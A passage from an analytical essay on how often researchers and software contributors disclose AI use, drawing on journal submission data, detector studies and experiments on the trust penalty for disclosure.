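That comparison comes from *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), which gets around step 3 by setting *m* to 1, its maximum. This gives the smallest share that fits the data. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. An LLM had therefore influenced at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, of those abstracts.

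To estimate the share of LLM-edited papers rather than only its minimum, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a set. If the set is well chosen, *m*, the share of LLM-edited papers that contain at least one of its words, is close to 1. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper also contains one, and the estimate becomes unstable. On simulated data, their estimates were within two percentage points of the true share.

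LLMs had influenced an estimated 52% of open-access biomedical papers from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025, reaching 89% by December 2025, according to an analysis of the papers' full text. Earlier estimates for 2024 were between 12% and 16%, mainly because they counted only the rise in word frequency (17 points for "these"), which always underestimates the share of papers influenced. Surveys fit the higher figures better. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing.

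The 89% covers papers with any sign of LLM editing, including polishing that some journals exempt, so it is not the share of papers that needed a declaration. In random passages of 255 words, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. The estimate also assumes that the vocabulary scientists use in their own writing has followed its earlier trend. If they have picked up habits from reading chatbot prose, the estimate is too high, and if they now avoid the telltale words, it is too low. Estimates also differ widely by country, with 85% for South Korea and 28% for the UK in 2025.

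### 76 declarations in 75,172 papers

In a February 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, He and Bu classified the policies of 5,114 journals and tested whether the policies had changed anything. They applied Liang's method to the adjectives in the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

AI-influenced text increased sharply from 2023 on, whether or not a journal had a policy. Average growth was about 4% a month at journals with a policy and 6% at journals without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.72). Three other ways of detecting AI text showed similar trends. Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in non-English-speaking countries and at journals that publish mostly open access, but having a policy made no significant difference within any of these groups.

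"Fail to curb the surge", a phrase from the article's title, is an odd criticism of rules that mostly permit AI. If a journal's authors used as much AI as everyone else and declared all of it, its disclosure rule would be completely successful but would look like a failure in this comparison.

The comparison doesn't show that policies have no effect on AI use, either. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare the months before with the months after. They acknowledge that some policies may have been too recent to affect published papers. Journals that received a lot of AI text may also have adopted policies sooner, which would hide any effect the policies had. Authors often choose a journal after writing the paper, and if it rejects them they send much the same text to another. The test compared only a few dozen monthly figures in each group,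 so it could have missed a modest difference.

To look for declarations, He and Bu used the full texts of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them from 2023 or later. A program searched these for phrases about AI use, and an LLM then judged which passages declared AI help with the writing, finding 76.

He and Bu give three figures for disclosure, which measure different things.

| Figure | Period | Share of what |
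|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2023 to early 2025 | All papers |
| 0.43% | First quarter of 2025 | All papers |
| 1 in 40 (2.5%) | First quarter of 2025 | Papers with signs of AI use |

The first figure is low partly because more than half of the papers came from 2023, when authors used AI much less, and many of those papers would have been written before the rules existed. The second figure, 0.43%, is more relevant now, but it represents at most 19 declarations because the sample had only 4,513 papers from 2025. The third figure compares that 0.43% with the estimated share of AI text in the same quarter, which must have been about 17%.

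Both parts of the 1-in-40 ratio are probably too low. If the true share of AI-assisted papers was nearer the 52% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for 2024, the ratio would be about 1 in 120. Part of the difference may come from counting sentences rather than papers. Other researchers, including some from Bu's group, interpret the result of Liang's method as a share of sentences, and many papers contain only a few AI-edited sentences.

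People who read papers by hand have found more declarations. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) examined 2,046 research articles from the first half of 2025 and found a statement about AI in 51 (2.5%). At least four said the authors had used no AI, and twelve were about interview transcription software. That leaves about 30 (1.5%) that declared editing or drafting. In radiology, the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB, 2025) reports a rate of 1.7% in nearly 2,000 papers. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, counted 28 declarations in 633 articles (4.4%) between January 2024 and May 2026.

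Medical authors may declare more than others, or He and Bu's program may have missed some declarations. Correcting both numbers changes the result little. If 1.5% of papers declared AI help with writing and 52% had it, about 3% of the papers with such help declared it.

Two-thirds of the 76 declarations were in journals with an AI policy, but 70% of the journals had one. Unless those journals supplied a much smaller share of the sampled papers, authors were about as likely to declare AI use in journals without a policy. With only 76 cases, this is weak evidence that policies made little difference, but it bears more directly on disclosure rules than the comparison of growth rates does.

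Alex Glynn, the Louisville data scientist, told Bradford that the study's findings were not an argument for AI detection software, which He and Bu had suggested developing further. Glynn also said he didn't accept that AI use in research was inevitable.

### Answers on the submission form

Published papers show only what authors told their readers. Three publishers have also counted what authors told the editors.

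In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring submitting authors to say whether and how they had used AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers the 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 of its journals received between April and November 2024. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. Of those who did, 87% said they had used it to improve their writing, and nearly a third did not name the tool.

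The team's regional comparisons appeared in three versions, and their odds ratios differ mainly because the comparison group changed. The conference abstract by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, reported that European authors had 3.61 times the odds of declaring AI use that authors in Oceania had. The preprint, which has the same title, used Asia as the comparison group and gave Europe a ratio of 1.28. The two results nearly agree, because Asia's ratio in the abstract was 2.87, and 3.61 divided by 2.87 is 1.26. The final version, a letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, kept Asia as the baseline and reported 1.28 for Europe and 1.75 for South America. Switching from Oceania to Asia was sensible, since the ratios against Oceania depended on about 14 declarations from the whole region.

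A second letter in *JAMA* covered more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025. These journals also require authors to answer a question about AI. MedPage Today's report on both letters, *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), gives an overall disclosure rate of 3.3% and says the rate rose from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end. About two-thirds of the declared uses were for correcting or refining language, and 5.5% were for drafting. Roy Perlis, who led the analysis, called AI use "absolutely underreported".

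The rise in declarations may not mean that authors became more forthcoming. Declarations increased about three and a half times, but over roughly the same years, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of AI use in biomedical papers rose fourfold, from 19% to 77%. If AI use among JAMA's authors followed that trend, the share of users who declared it stayed about the same.

The most useful of the three analyses is from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which measured both numbers on its own submissions. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a commercial detector made by Pangram Labs flagged 23% of abstracts submitted to AACR's ten journals in 2024. To check for false alarms, AACR ran the detector on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged 40 (0.22%). Most of the 23% must therefore be correct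 detections, though nobody knows how many AI-edited abstracts the detector missed.

AACR required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted. Fewer than 25% of those who used it did so, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). An upper limit like this follows from the figures for the first half of 2025, when an AI-text detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts and 9% of all submissions came with a declaration. Even if every declaration came with a flagged manuscript, only a quarter of the flagged manuscripts would have had one.

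The next table presents these results in comparable terms. The BMJ and JAMA teams did not estimate actual use, so the table uses Holzwarth and colleagues' general biomedical estimates for their journals. The lower figure is for abstracts alone and the higher one for whole papers.

| Papers | Declared AI use | Estimated to have used AI | Share of AI users who declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu's sample, early 2025 | 0.43% | 17% | 2.5% |
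| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | 31–52% | 11–18% |
| JAMA Network submissions, late 2025 | 6% | 53–77% | 8–11% |
| AACR submissions, early 2025 | 9% | 36% | At most 25% |

The borrowed estimates could be well off for particular journals. JAMA, for instance, is American, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that only 39% of US papers used AI in 2025. At that rate, about 15% of JAMA's AI users would have declared it. For more than half to have declared it, actual use would have to be below 12%. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, did find a rate that low, using a detector that flagged 11.3% of the articles *JAMA Network Open* published in March 2025. But the detector was designed to flag only articles with more than 10% AI-generated text, so it would have missed much light editing.

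Exemptions for light editing explain some nondisclosure in general, but less of it here. The JAMA question explicitly covers editing, and most authors who disclosed AI use to either publisher had used it for editing.

### Whether a direct question draws more declarations

An author can overlook a sentence in a journal's instructions but has to answer a compulsory question before submitting. This probably affects disclosure. The rates in the table look much higher for submission forms than for He and Bu's published papers.

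The best available comparison of disclosure on forms and in acknowledgements comes from one journal, *JAMA Network Open*. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an earlier version of the JAMA analysis, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use on the form for 4.1% of manuscripts sent to the journal. Wolfrath and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 of its articles and found a declaration in 15, or 0.2%.

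The twentyfold gap overstates how often authors disclosed AI use to the journal but not to readers. The published articles go back to January 2022, before ChatGPT was released and well before the journal asked about AI. If all 15 declarations came from the later half of the articles, the rate in that half would be about 0.4%. Wolfrath and colleagues also counted only help with writing, while the form covers other uses, and manuscripts with a declaration were less likely to reach review. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap, so some authors do seem to have told the editor about AI use that their published articles didn't disclose.

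That suggests another explanation for the higher disclosure rates on forms. Authors may find it easier to give an answer that only the editors will see than a statement permanently attached to the paper. If so, fewer authors might disclose to a journal that published their answers.

The detector that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged 195 of the articles, of which six (3.1%) had a declaration of LLM use. It missed nine of the 15 articles with a declaration, but this doesn't bias the percentage if it missed undeclared use equally often. False alarms are a bigger concern, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots were popular and only 2.7% over the whole period. The true disclosure rate was therefore probably higher than 3.1%, though six cases are too few to show by how much.

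Comparisons between journals are less favourable to asking authors directly. The ophthalmology journal found declarations in 4.4% of its published articles, more than the JAMA Network got on average by asking everyone. The fields and dates differ, so this doesn't prove much either way. The BMJ team had no figures from before it introduced its question, and concluded in the preprint that compulsory questions "may have only limited value".

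Authors can disclose their AI use accurately only if they recognise that the question covers it. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a reply to a reader's letter, the JAMA team suggested that authors may have different views about which uses they should disclose. Someone who thinks of Grammarly as a spell checker will answer "no" in good faith when asked whether they used AI. A form that listed translation, editing, drafting and analysis separately would probably get more accurate answers than a single box. A publisher could easily test this by showing each version to a random half of its authors.

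BMJ and JAMA require authors to answer a question about AI use, so an author who used AI and does not disclose it there has answered falsely, if she understood the question. At a journal that only instructs authors to disclose AI use, she has omitted information without making a false statement.

### Declarations in code

Researchers have good counts of the software contributions that declare AI use, but almost no data on how many contributions used it, which they would need to calculate a disclosure rate. The word-frequency method works on papers because scientists in any field can write "these" or "potential". The words in a program come largely from the programming language and the project's existing names, and they change as the project does, so it is much harder to estimate how often a word would have appeared without AI. The companies that sell coding tools know which suggestions their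 users accepted, but outsiders don't have that data.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied what developers say about their own AI use in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*. They narrowed 207,062 GitHub repositories down to 14,785 established, active projects. In February 2024 they searched these projects' commit messages, code comments and documentation for "ChatGPT" and "Copilot". They checked the 3,004 hits by hand, because many had nothing to do with generated content, and kept 1,292 mentions from 156 projects.

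About 1% of the nearly 15,000 projects contained any admission of AI use. That figure is slightly too high, since the 1,292 mentions include passages that only discuss or regulate the tools. A single project, the website code of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap, accounted for 1,000 of the mentions because its developers had reused pull request descriptions written by Copilot as commit messages.

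The other 99% of projects may have used no AI, used it without saying so, or mentioned a tool that wasn't in the search. The study can't distinguish these cases and wasn't designed to. Xiao and colleagues examined what developers use AI for and how they describe it, and identified 32 tasks. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), a separate project, repeats its researchers' own 2024 analysis and extends it to Copilot. It also covers tasks and attitudes, and does not estimate how much AI use goes unmentioned.

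The 1% figure is also out of date. In early 2024, most AI help with code came from completions in the editor or from a chatbot in another window, and neither left a trace in the commit. Some agents now sign their commits by default, so a new count would be higher, but it would partly reflect the tools' settings. If one popular tool changed its default, the apparent disclosure rate could halve.

Figures from single projects have the same gap. About half of Ghostty's pull requests carried a declaration, against about 5% of the changes in a test version of Linux. Ghostty's contributors may be ten times as likely as the kernel's to disclose AI use, or they may just use more AI. Even if every Ghostty pull request involved AI, about half were declared, so the disclosure rate there was at least about 50%. The same reasoning shows only that the kernel's rate was at least about 5%.

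A project could get a second, rough estimate of AI use by surveying its contributors. Maintainers could pick a few hundred recent patches at random, send each author an anonymous questionnaire about AI use on that patch, and compare the number who report using AI with the number of labels. Asking about a particular patch matters because a developer who uses AI every week may still have written that one by hand. People who hide their AI use might not reply, so the result would probably still be too low, but it would give the project a minimum.

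## Why contributors do not disclose

Some contributors who use AI without declaring it don't realise that a rule covers what they did. Others find declaring too much work, fear that it will count against them, or reject the rule on principle. A clearer form would help contributors who don't realise the rule applies to them, but it would do little for those who fear the consequences of declaring.

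In The Scholarly Kitchen in January 2026, Avi Staiman gave six reasons why researchers don't disclose AI use: fear of rejection, unclear rules, effort without reward, AI features they haven't noticed, a belief that AI help resembles plagiarism, and weak enforcement. He has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI and often asks them whether they report it, but these conversations are not a survey. He also owns an author-services company with growing demand for "de-AI" work, which removes signs that an AI wrote or translated a text. People who pay for that are probably more anxious than most, so he may overestimate how common fear is.

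### Not knowing what counts

Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, discussed disclosure with 11 academics, all of whom had used AI in their research. Eight had never written a disclosure statement. A professor who was also a reviewer and editor said she asked AI only to improve her language, and "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the session she remembered that she had also asked it for punchier titles.

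Authors may also forget what AI contributed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came up with ideas and wrote alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed the two. A paper can take a year or more, which gives authors longer to forget. Staiman thinks they can also use AI features built into ordinary office software without being fully aware of it.

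Other contributors know that they used AI but think their own work on the output makes disclosure unnecessary. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (Kashif et al., 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of developers who used AI-generated code. It found that 23.4% never declared it, mainly because they had heavily modified the code or saw no need. One respondent checked the code personally and felt that "the AI is just there to speed things up". The true share is probably higher, because some invitations went to people whose projects already contained declarations.

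An early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report using AI for a task he could have done himself. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but a reviewer needs to know about an unchecked AI analysis even if the author could have done it by hand. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes how such reasoning can become an excuse. Authors compare themselves with people who accept whatever a chatbot writes rather than with people who don't use one, so their own use seems too minor to mention.

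### The effort of declaring

Some journals ask for only a general statement, while others ask for an appendix with screenshots of every chat. According to Staiman, a proper disclosure can take hours, and authors get nothing for it.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested a form that asks authors to rate how much AI support they had in each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and turns the answers into a disclosure statement. Thirty-one academics wrote statements about one of their own papers with and without the form. With it, their statements were 127 characters longer on average and more complete, and they felt no less comfortable with them. But these were practice statements that no editor would read, so the study is better evidence that a form reduces the effort of disclosing than that it reduces the fear.

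Effort explains less of the silence in software, where a programmer can add an "Assisted-by:" line in seconds.

### Fear of the consequences

Staiman considers fear the main reason researchers do not disclose AI use. A submission has to pass several editors and reviewers, and any one of them who dislikes AI could recommend rejection. He compares researchers to drinkers who trust their own judgement about whether they are fit to drive but not anyone else's.

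Survey evidence partly supports him. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, more than 90% of whom accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions. They were more divided about having AI generate text. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, cites what appears to be the same survey, in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had not disclosed a section that AI wrote for them, and 47% were willing to do the same. Many researchers would therefore hide a use of AI that their colleagues disagree about, but the figures don't show whether fear is the reason.

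Fear seems to be weaker inside a company that encourages AI, where engineers have less reason to worry than a stranger who sends a patch to a sceptical project. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes a study at a large technology company that had given its engineers an AI coding assistant. The study asked 919 engineers how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75, so most expected little or no harm. Of those who expected a large penalty, 33% had adopted the tool, compared with 61% of those who expected a minimal one. Fear may therefore lead some people to avoid AI instead of hiding it.

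Journals do little to reassure authors. Li read 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and advisory bodies, and found that only Wiley tells authors that disclosed AI use is not grounds for rejection. Wiley says this in its guidelines for authors but not in those for reviewers, whose judgement authors fear.

### Experiments on the disclosure penalty

A disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, credit or chance of acceptance that a contributor suffers for declaring AI use. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona looked for one in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use than in those that did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

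- Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust still fell if the person added that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, a summary from the journal that published the study, reports that trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so AI help makes the work seem less legitimate.

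People lost even more trust when someone else revealed their AI use, for example with an AI detector, than when they disclosed it themselves. Schilke and Reimann conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may be the better policy. That follows only if exposure is likely enough.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied how people judge colleagues who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* covers four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, which Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes in more detail:

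1. The researchers asked 497 people to imagine using either an AI tool or an ordinary one at work. Those in the AI group expected others to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about the tool.
2. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or none. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others.
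3. Next, 1,718 people played hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer daily users.
4. The last 1,006 participants judged candidates for manual or digital tasks. For digital tasks that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared.

The last two results matter most for disclosure rules because they suggest that the penalty depends on who is judging and whether AI seems appropriate for the job. In a project full of AI users, there may be almost no penalty.

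An experiment on code supports the same conclusion. In the working paper *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Çıtak reports that those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, at 6.18 rather than 6.80 on an 11-point scale (d = −0.31). With an effect of that size, a random rating from the group told about AI would be lower than a random rating from the other group about 59% of the time. Engineers who had adopted an AI tool applied no measurable penalty, while those who had not adopted one rated the author 0.90 points lower when told about the AI use.

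The engineers' ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly. This is reassuring for contributors who only want a patch merged, but less so for those who want maintainers to remember them as good programmers.

### What is known about reviewers

None of these experiments involved peer review. As of November 2026, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, knew of no study that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The nearest studies disagree:

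- Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, had experts edit abstracts written by people or by an AI, and other experts accept or reject them. The source made no difference to acceptance, but the reviewers didn't know it.
- Hazra and colleagues also cite a German experiment in which evaluators preferred academic texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated.
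- Leysen and colleagues cite a study of machine-learning experts who read abstracts written by people, generated by an LLM or edited by one. Those who knew which was which most often chose the edited version.
- Li cites an experiment in which disclosing AI help lowered readers' ratings of a text and made the ratings more varied, mainly when the AI had generated content. *When disclosure rules are not enough* cautions that evidence of this kind comes from non-experts, and that reviewers may respond differently.

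Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use alongside people. They took 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the AI-use statement. Six AI systems then produced 23,652 reviews, rating the papers from 0 to 10. No system significantly lowered its rating when the statement mentioned help with writing, code or research. Three of the six lowered their ratings by between 0.11 and 0.48 points when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, even though it also said the authors had reviewed each step. All six lowered their ratings, in one case by 4.12 points, when the statement said an AI had done everything. That was also the only statement about AI use in which the authors didn't take responsibility, which could account for some of the drop.

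*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined code review on 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025. Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, but the comments stayed neutral in tone. Kraishan found the commits by searching for words such as "copilot" and "claude", so the comparison is mostly between open credit and vaguer mentions of AI, rather than between disclosure and silence. Disclosure rules are meant to prompt more questions. Contributors may find the questions tiresome, but they are a milder consequence than the rejection that Staiman's researchers fear.

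### When silence pays

Let *L* be what a contributor loses on average by declaring AI use, *p* the chance that someone discovers undeclared use, and *S* what she would lose if they did. She gains by staying silent if *L* > *pS*.

Leysen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of *L* for one case. They simulated a conference that accepted 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's assessment. One of the systems rejected 13 percentage points more of the accepted papers when they reported agent work than when it reviewed them again unchanged. An author who can't tell whether her paper would be accepted therefore lowers her chance of acceptance by at least 0.274 × 13, or about 3.6, percentage points if she reports agent work. If a published paper is worth 100 points to her, *L* is about 4.

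The values of *S* in the table are invented, but they show how much depends on the sanction.

| What happens if someone finds out | *S* | Silence pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| The journal asks her to add a statement | 5 | 80% |
| She loses the paper | 100 | 4% |
| She loses the paper and as much again in reputation | 200 | 2% |
| She loses a job worth ten papers to her | 1,000 | 0.4% |

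If she had used AI only to polish her writing, the same reviewers would not have marked her down, so staying silent would have saved her only the time it takes to write a sentence. Contributors have the strongest incentive to hide work done by AI agents, which is the use reviewers have most reason to know about.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that authors will comply minimally with disclosure rules if disclosure lowers a manuscript's perceived quality, and it is probably right. An author who writes that AI helped "to improve grammar" avoids most of that loss and can point to the disclosure if anyone asks. One academic told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that such a sentence could "mask" a much larger role, and another planned to "keep it high level". The article's further claim that such a system won't produce truthful disclosure "at any level of mandate"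 is too strong, because a large enough sanction can outweigh the loss in perceived quality even if discovery is unlikely, and some people disclose against their own interest because they would feel dishonest otherwise.

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had helped design the research or people had done little of the work. In 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, however, authors frequently disclosed help with writing, which the respondents thought less necessary to mention. Some authors may have been understating how they used AI, though help with writing may also be the most common use.

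An unenforced disclosure rule can leave honest authors worse off than no rule would. Suppose 100 authors submit equally good AI-assisted papers for 40 places, so each has a 40% chance. Only 20 of them disclose when a rule requires it. If disclosing lowers an author's chance by 4 percentage points, to 36%, those 20 get 7.2 places on average instead of 8. The other 80 get the remaining 32.8, which raises their chance to 41%.

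Sanctions also affect established contributors more than newcomers. A programmer who has spent years building a reputation in a project risks losing it, but a stranger with a new account can open another.

### Who pays most

Authors who write in a second language often have more to declare. Elsevier requires authors to declare AI translation, which native English speakers don't need. Yi Bu told Bradford that researchers "find value in these tools for overcoming language barriers". If reviewers mark down every paper that declares AI use, the rule puts people who didn't grow up with English at a disadvantage.

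The size of that penalty is unclear. The AI reviewers did not mark work down for help with writing, and most academics accept AI translation. But Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even in people who had used AI only to proofread. Explaining the reason for using AI may not help much. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK, who thought worse of AI users even when those users were honest and had good reasons. The effect was strongest for personal messages such as apologies, so it may be weaker for a translated methods section.

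Staying silent doesn't fully protect these authors. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2025) study the harm people suffer when others merely suspect them of using AI, and warn that it may fall mostly on marginalised groups. An author who discloses that she used AI for translation gives the reviewer an innocent explanation for prose that sounds like a chatbot's. At a Wiley journal, she could tell only the editor, because Li found that disclosures there go in the cover letter.

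The engineers in the code experiment penalised women more for using AI. It lowered a woman's competence rating by 0.83 points and a man's by 0.41. Men who had not adopted AI rated women who used it 1.79 points lower. Fortune (2026) reports a similar result for two identical AI-generated résumés, one from "Emily Clarke" and one from "James Clarke". Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted. Both groups of reviewers knew about the AI, so this result could reflect ordinary bias against women instead of a penalty for using AI. The code experiment can separate the two because it also included women who hadn't used AI. Journals that hide authors' names from reviewers prevent this unfairness, but open-source projects usually display a name or username beside every change.

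Newcomers probably face a larger penalty for disclosing AI use than established contributors do. Participants in Reif and colleagues' experiments were judging strangers, and Reif thinks the penalty may be smaller when people already know each other. A maintainer with a long record can declare AI use and expect colleagues to judge her by that record. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes a scientific project in which half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, and one maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

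An outsider who is just as open may get a different response. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that projects' most common measures against low-quality AI contributions included closing pull requests aggressively and banning users. The paper lists the effect of these measures on legitimate contributors as planned future work. Until that effect is studied, a careful beginner has little basis for estimating the consequences of declaring her AI use.

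### Objections of principle

Some contributors understand the rule and could easily follow it, but think it is wrong. Several people who commented on Staiman's article wanted publishers to judge submissions by their quality alone, since authors are responsible for every word anyway. Leysen and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer shouldn't mark a paper down because a master's student collected the data, and that some journals hide authors' names to keep reviewers focused on the work. They argue that an AI-use statement can sway a reviewer in much the same way as a famous name.

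Staiman replied that he agreed in principle, but that even a good reviewer can't detect some of the problems AI causes, particularly in data. His argument is strong for research but weak for prose, because a reader can check whether a paragraph makes sense but can't tell from a finished table that a model invented some of the values. His argument therefore supports rules like ACM's, which cover AI use in the research but not in the writing.

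Leysen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which authors still declare AI use but the venue withholds the statement from an AI reviewer that rates papers. Withholding it from human reviewers too would remove the penalty at that stage. But many software maintainers want this information before they read a patch, so this approach suits journals better than open-source projects.

Another objection is that people's working habits are their own business. A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) had used Dragon, a voice recognition program, for many years because of a disability, and would resent having it classed with ChatGPT. Declaring AI use could reveal such a person's medical condition. Some of the academics who met Ahmetoglu and colleagues proposed software that logs AI use as it happens, but others feared that this would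 turn disclosure into monitoring.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that researchers have always described their methods when these affect the result, and that a rule can exempt assistive technology, as Elsevier's does. This answers the objection to requiring a sentence about what the AI contributed, but it is less convincing for full transcripts, which also record an author's false starts and stupid questions.

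The remaining objection is that the rules themselves create stigma, because only AI users have to disclose anything. One academic in Ahmetoglu's sessions had seen colleagues use AI in ways she found "more admirable than judgable", yet thought disclosure always looked like policing. Alex Glynn, the Louisville data scientist, rejects this kind of caution. He told Bradford he would describe undisclosed AI use as "a lie" and compared it to an undisclosed conflict of interest.

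Glynn is right about an author who answers "no" to a question she understands. But reviewers broadly know what to do with a conflict of interest, his point of comparison, whereas Li found no policy explaining how to weigh a statement about AI. Li proposes that reviewers' guidelines rule out marking a paper down merely for disclosed AI use, which a publisher could do in one sentence. Li also proposes that they explain how to read a statement and distinguish between kinds of use. Authors who suspect they were penalized for disclosing should have somewhere to complain.

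### Whether disclosure will become normal

Many supporters of disclosure expect the stigma to fade as more people declare their AI use. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating* (2026), from the software company Mozilla.ai, calls secrecy about AI "outdated" now that well-known programmers use it openly. The company's any-llm project asks every contributor to tick one of three boxes, all of them acceptable: no AI, AI for drafting or refactoring, or fully AI-generated. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the code can criticise it frankly and suggest better prompts, without worrying about insulting a person by implying that a bot wrote it.

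Experience with AI seems to go with tolerance. Engineers who used it applied no penalty in the code experiment, and frequent users in Reif and colleagues' studies were less likely to think AI users lazy. However, Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent AI users lost trust in people who disclosed using it. All these studies compare different people at one moment, so they don't show that anyone becomes more tolerant with time. Supporters also can't count on younger people being more tolerant. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for family doctors, and the penalty for using AI was stronger among younger participants.

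Disclosure has become more common in some places. In Kraishan's sample of commits, the share that explicitly credited AI rose from almost zero in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025, partly because some tools add the credit automatically. Leysen and colleagues report that 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had an AI-use statement. The conference made the statement compulsory for 2027, and none of the 160 submissions in a random sample reported using no AI, so a declaration there no longer singles anyone out.

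Without such a requirement, the first people to declare AI use bear the full penalty, while those who declare later face a more relaxed audience. A compulsory question is supposed to solve this by making everyone answer at once, but most BMJ and JAMA authors who used AI still don't appear to disclose it. ICLR may do better because its authors and reviewers are machine-learning researchers, who have less reason to be embarrassed about using the technology they study.

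Even at ICLR, the declarations that have become normal mostly cover minor uses of AI. Nearly all of the 2026 statements mentioned editing or polishing. In the 2027 sample, 24 of the 160 statements described an AI agent doing research work largely on its own, and three of the six AI reviewers lowered their ratings for this kind of use. The declarations most useful to a reviewer may therefore be the last that authors can make without risking a lower rating.

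## Checking for undeclared AI use and punishing it

An editor or maintainer who suspects hidden AI use usually has to judge from the work itself. Detectors have become good at recognising LLM-written prose, but a high score doesn't show that the author broke a disclosure rule. The clearest evidence, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, mostly exposes people who didn't check the AI's output, and most known punishments have gone to these people.

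### Evidence of AI use and evidence of carelessness

A few traces in a manuscript nearly prove that AI was used. If it contains the sentence "would you like me to make any changes?", a chatbot almost certainly wrote the surrounding passage, and none of the authors read it properly. The main exception is a paper about chatbots that quotes their output.

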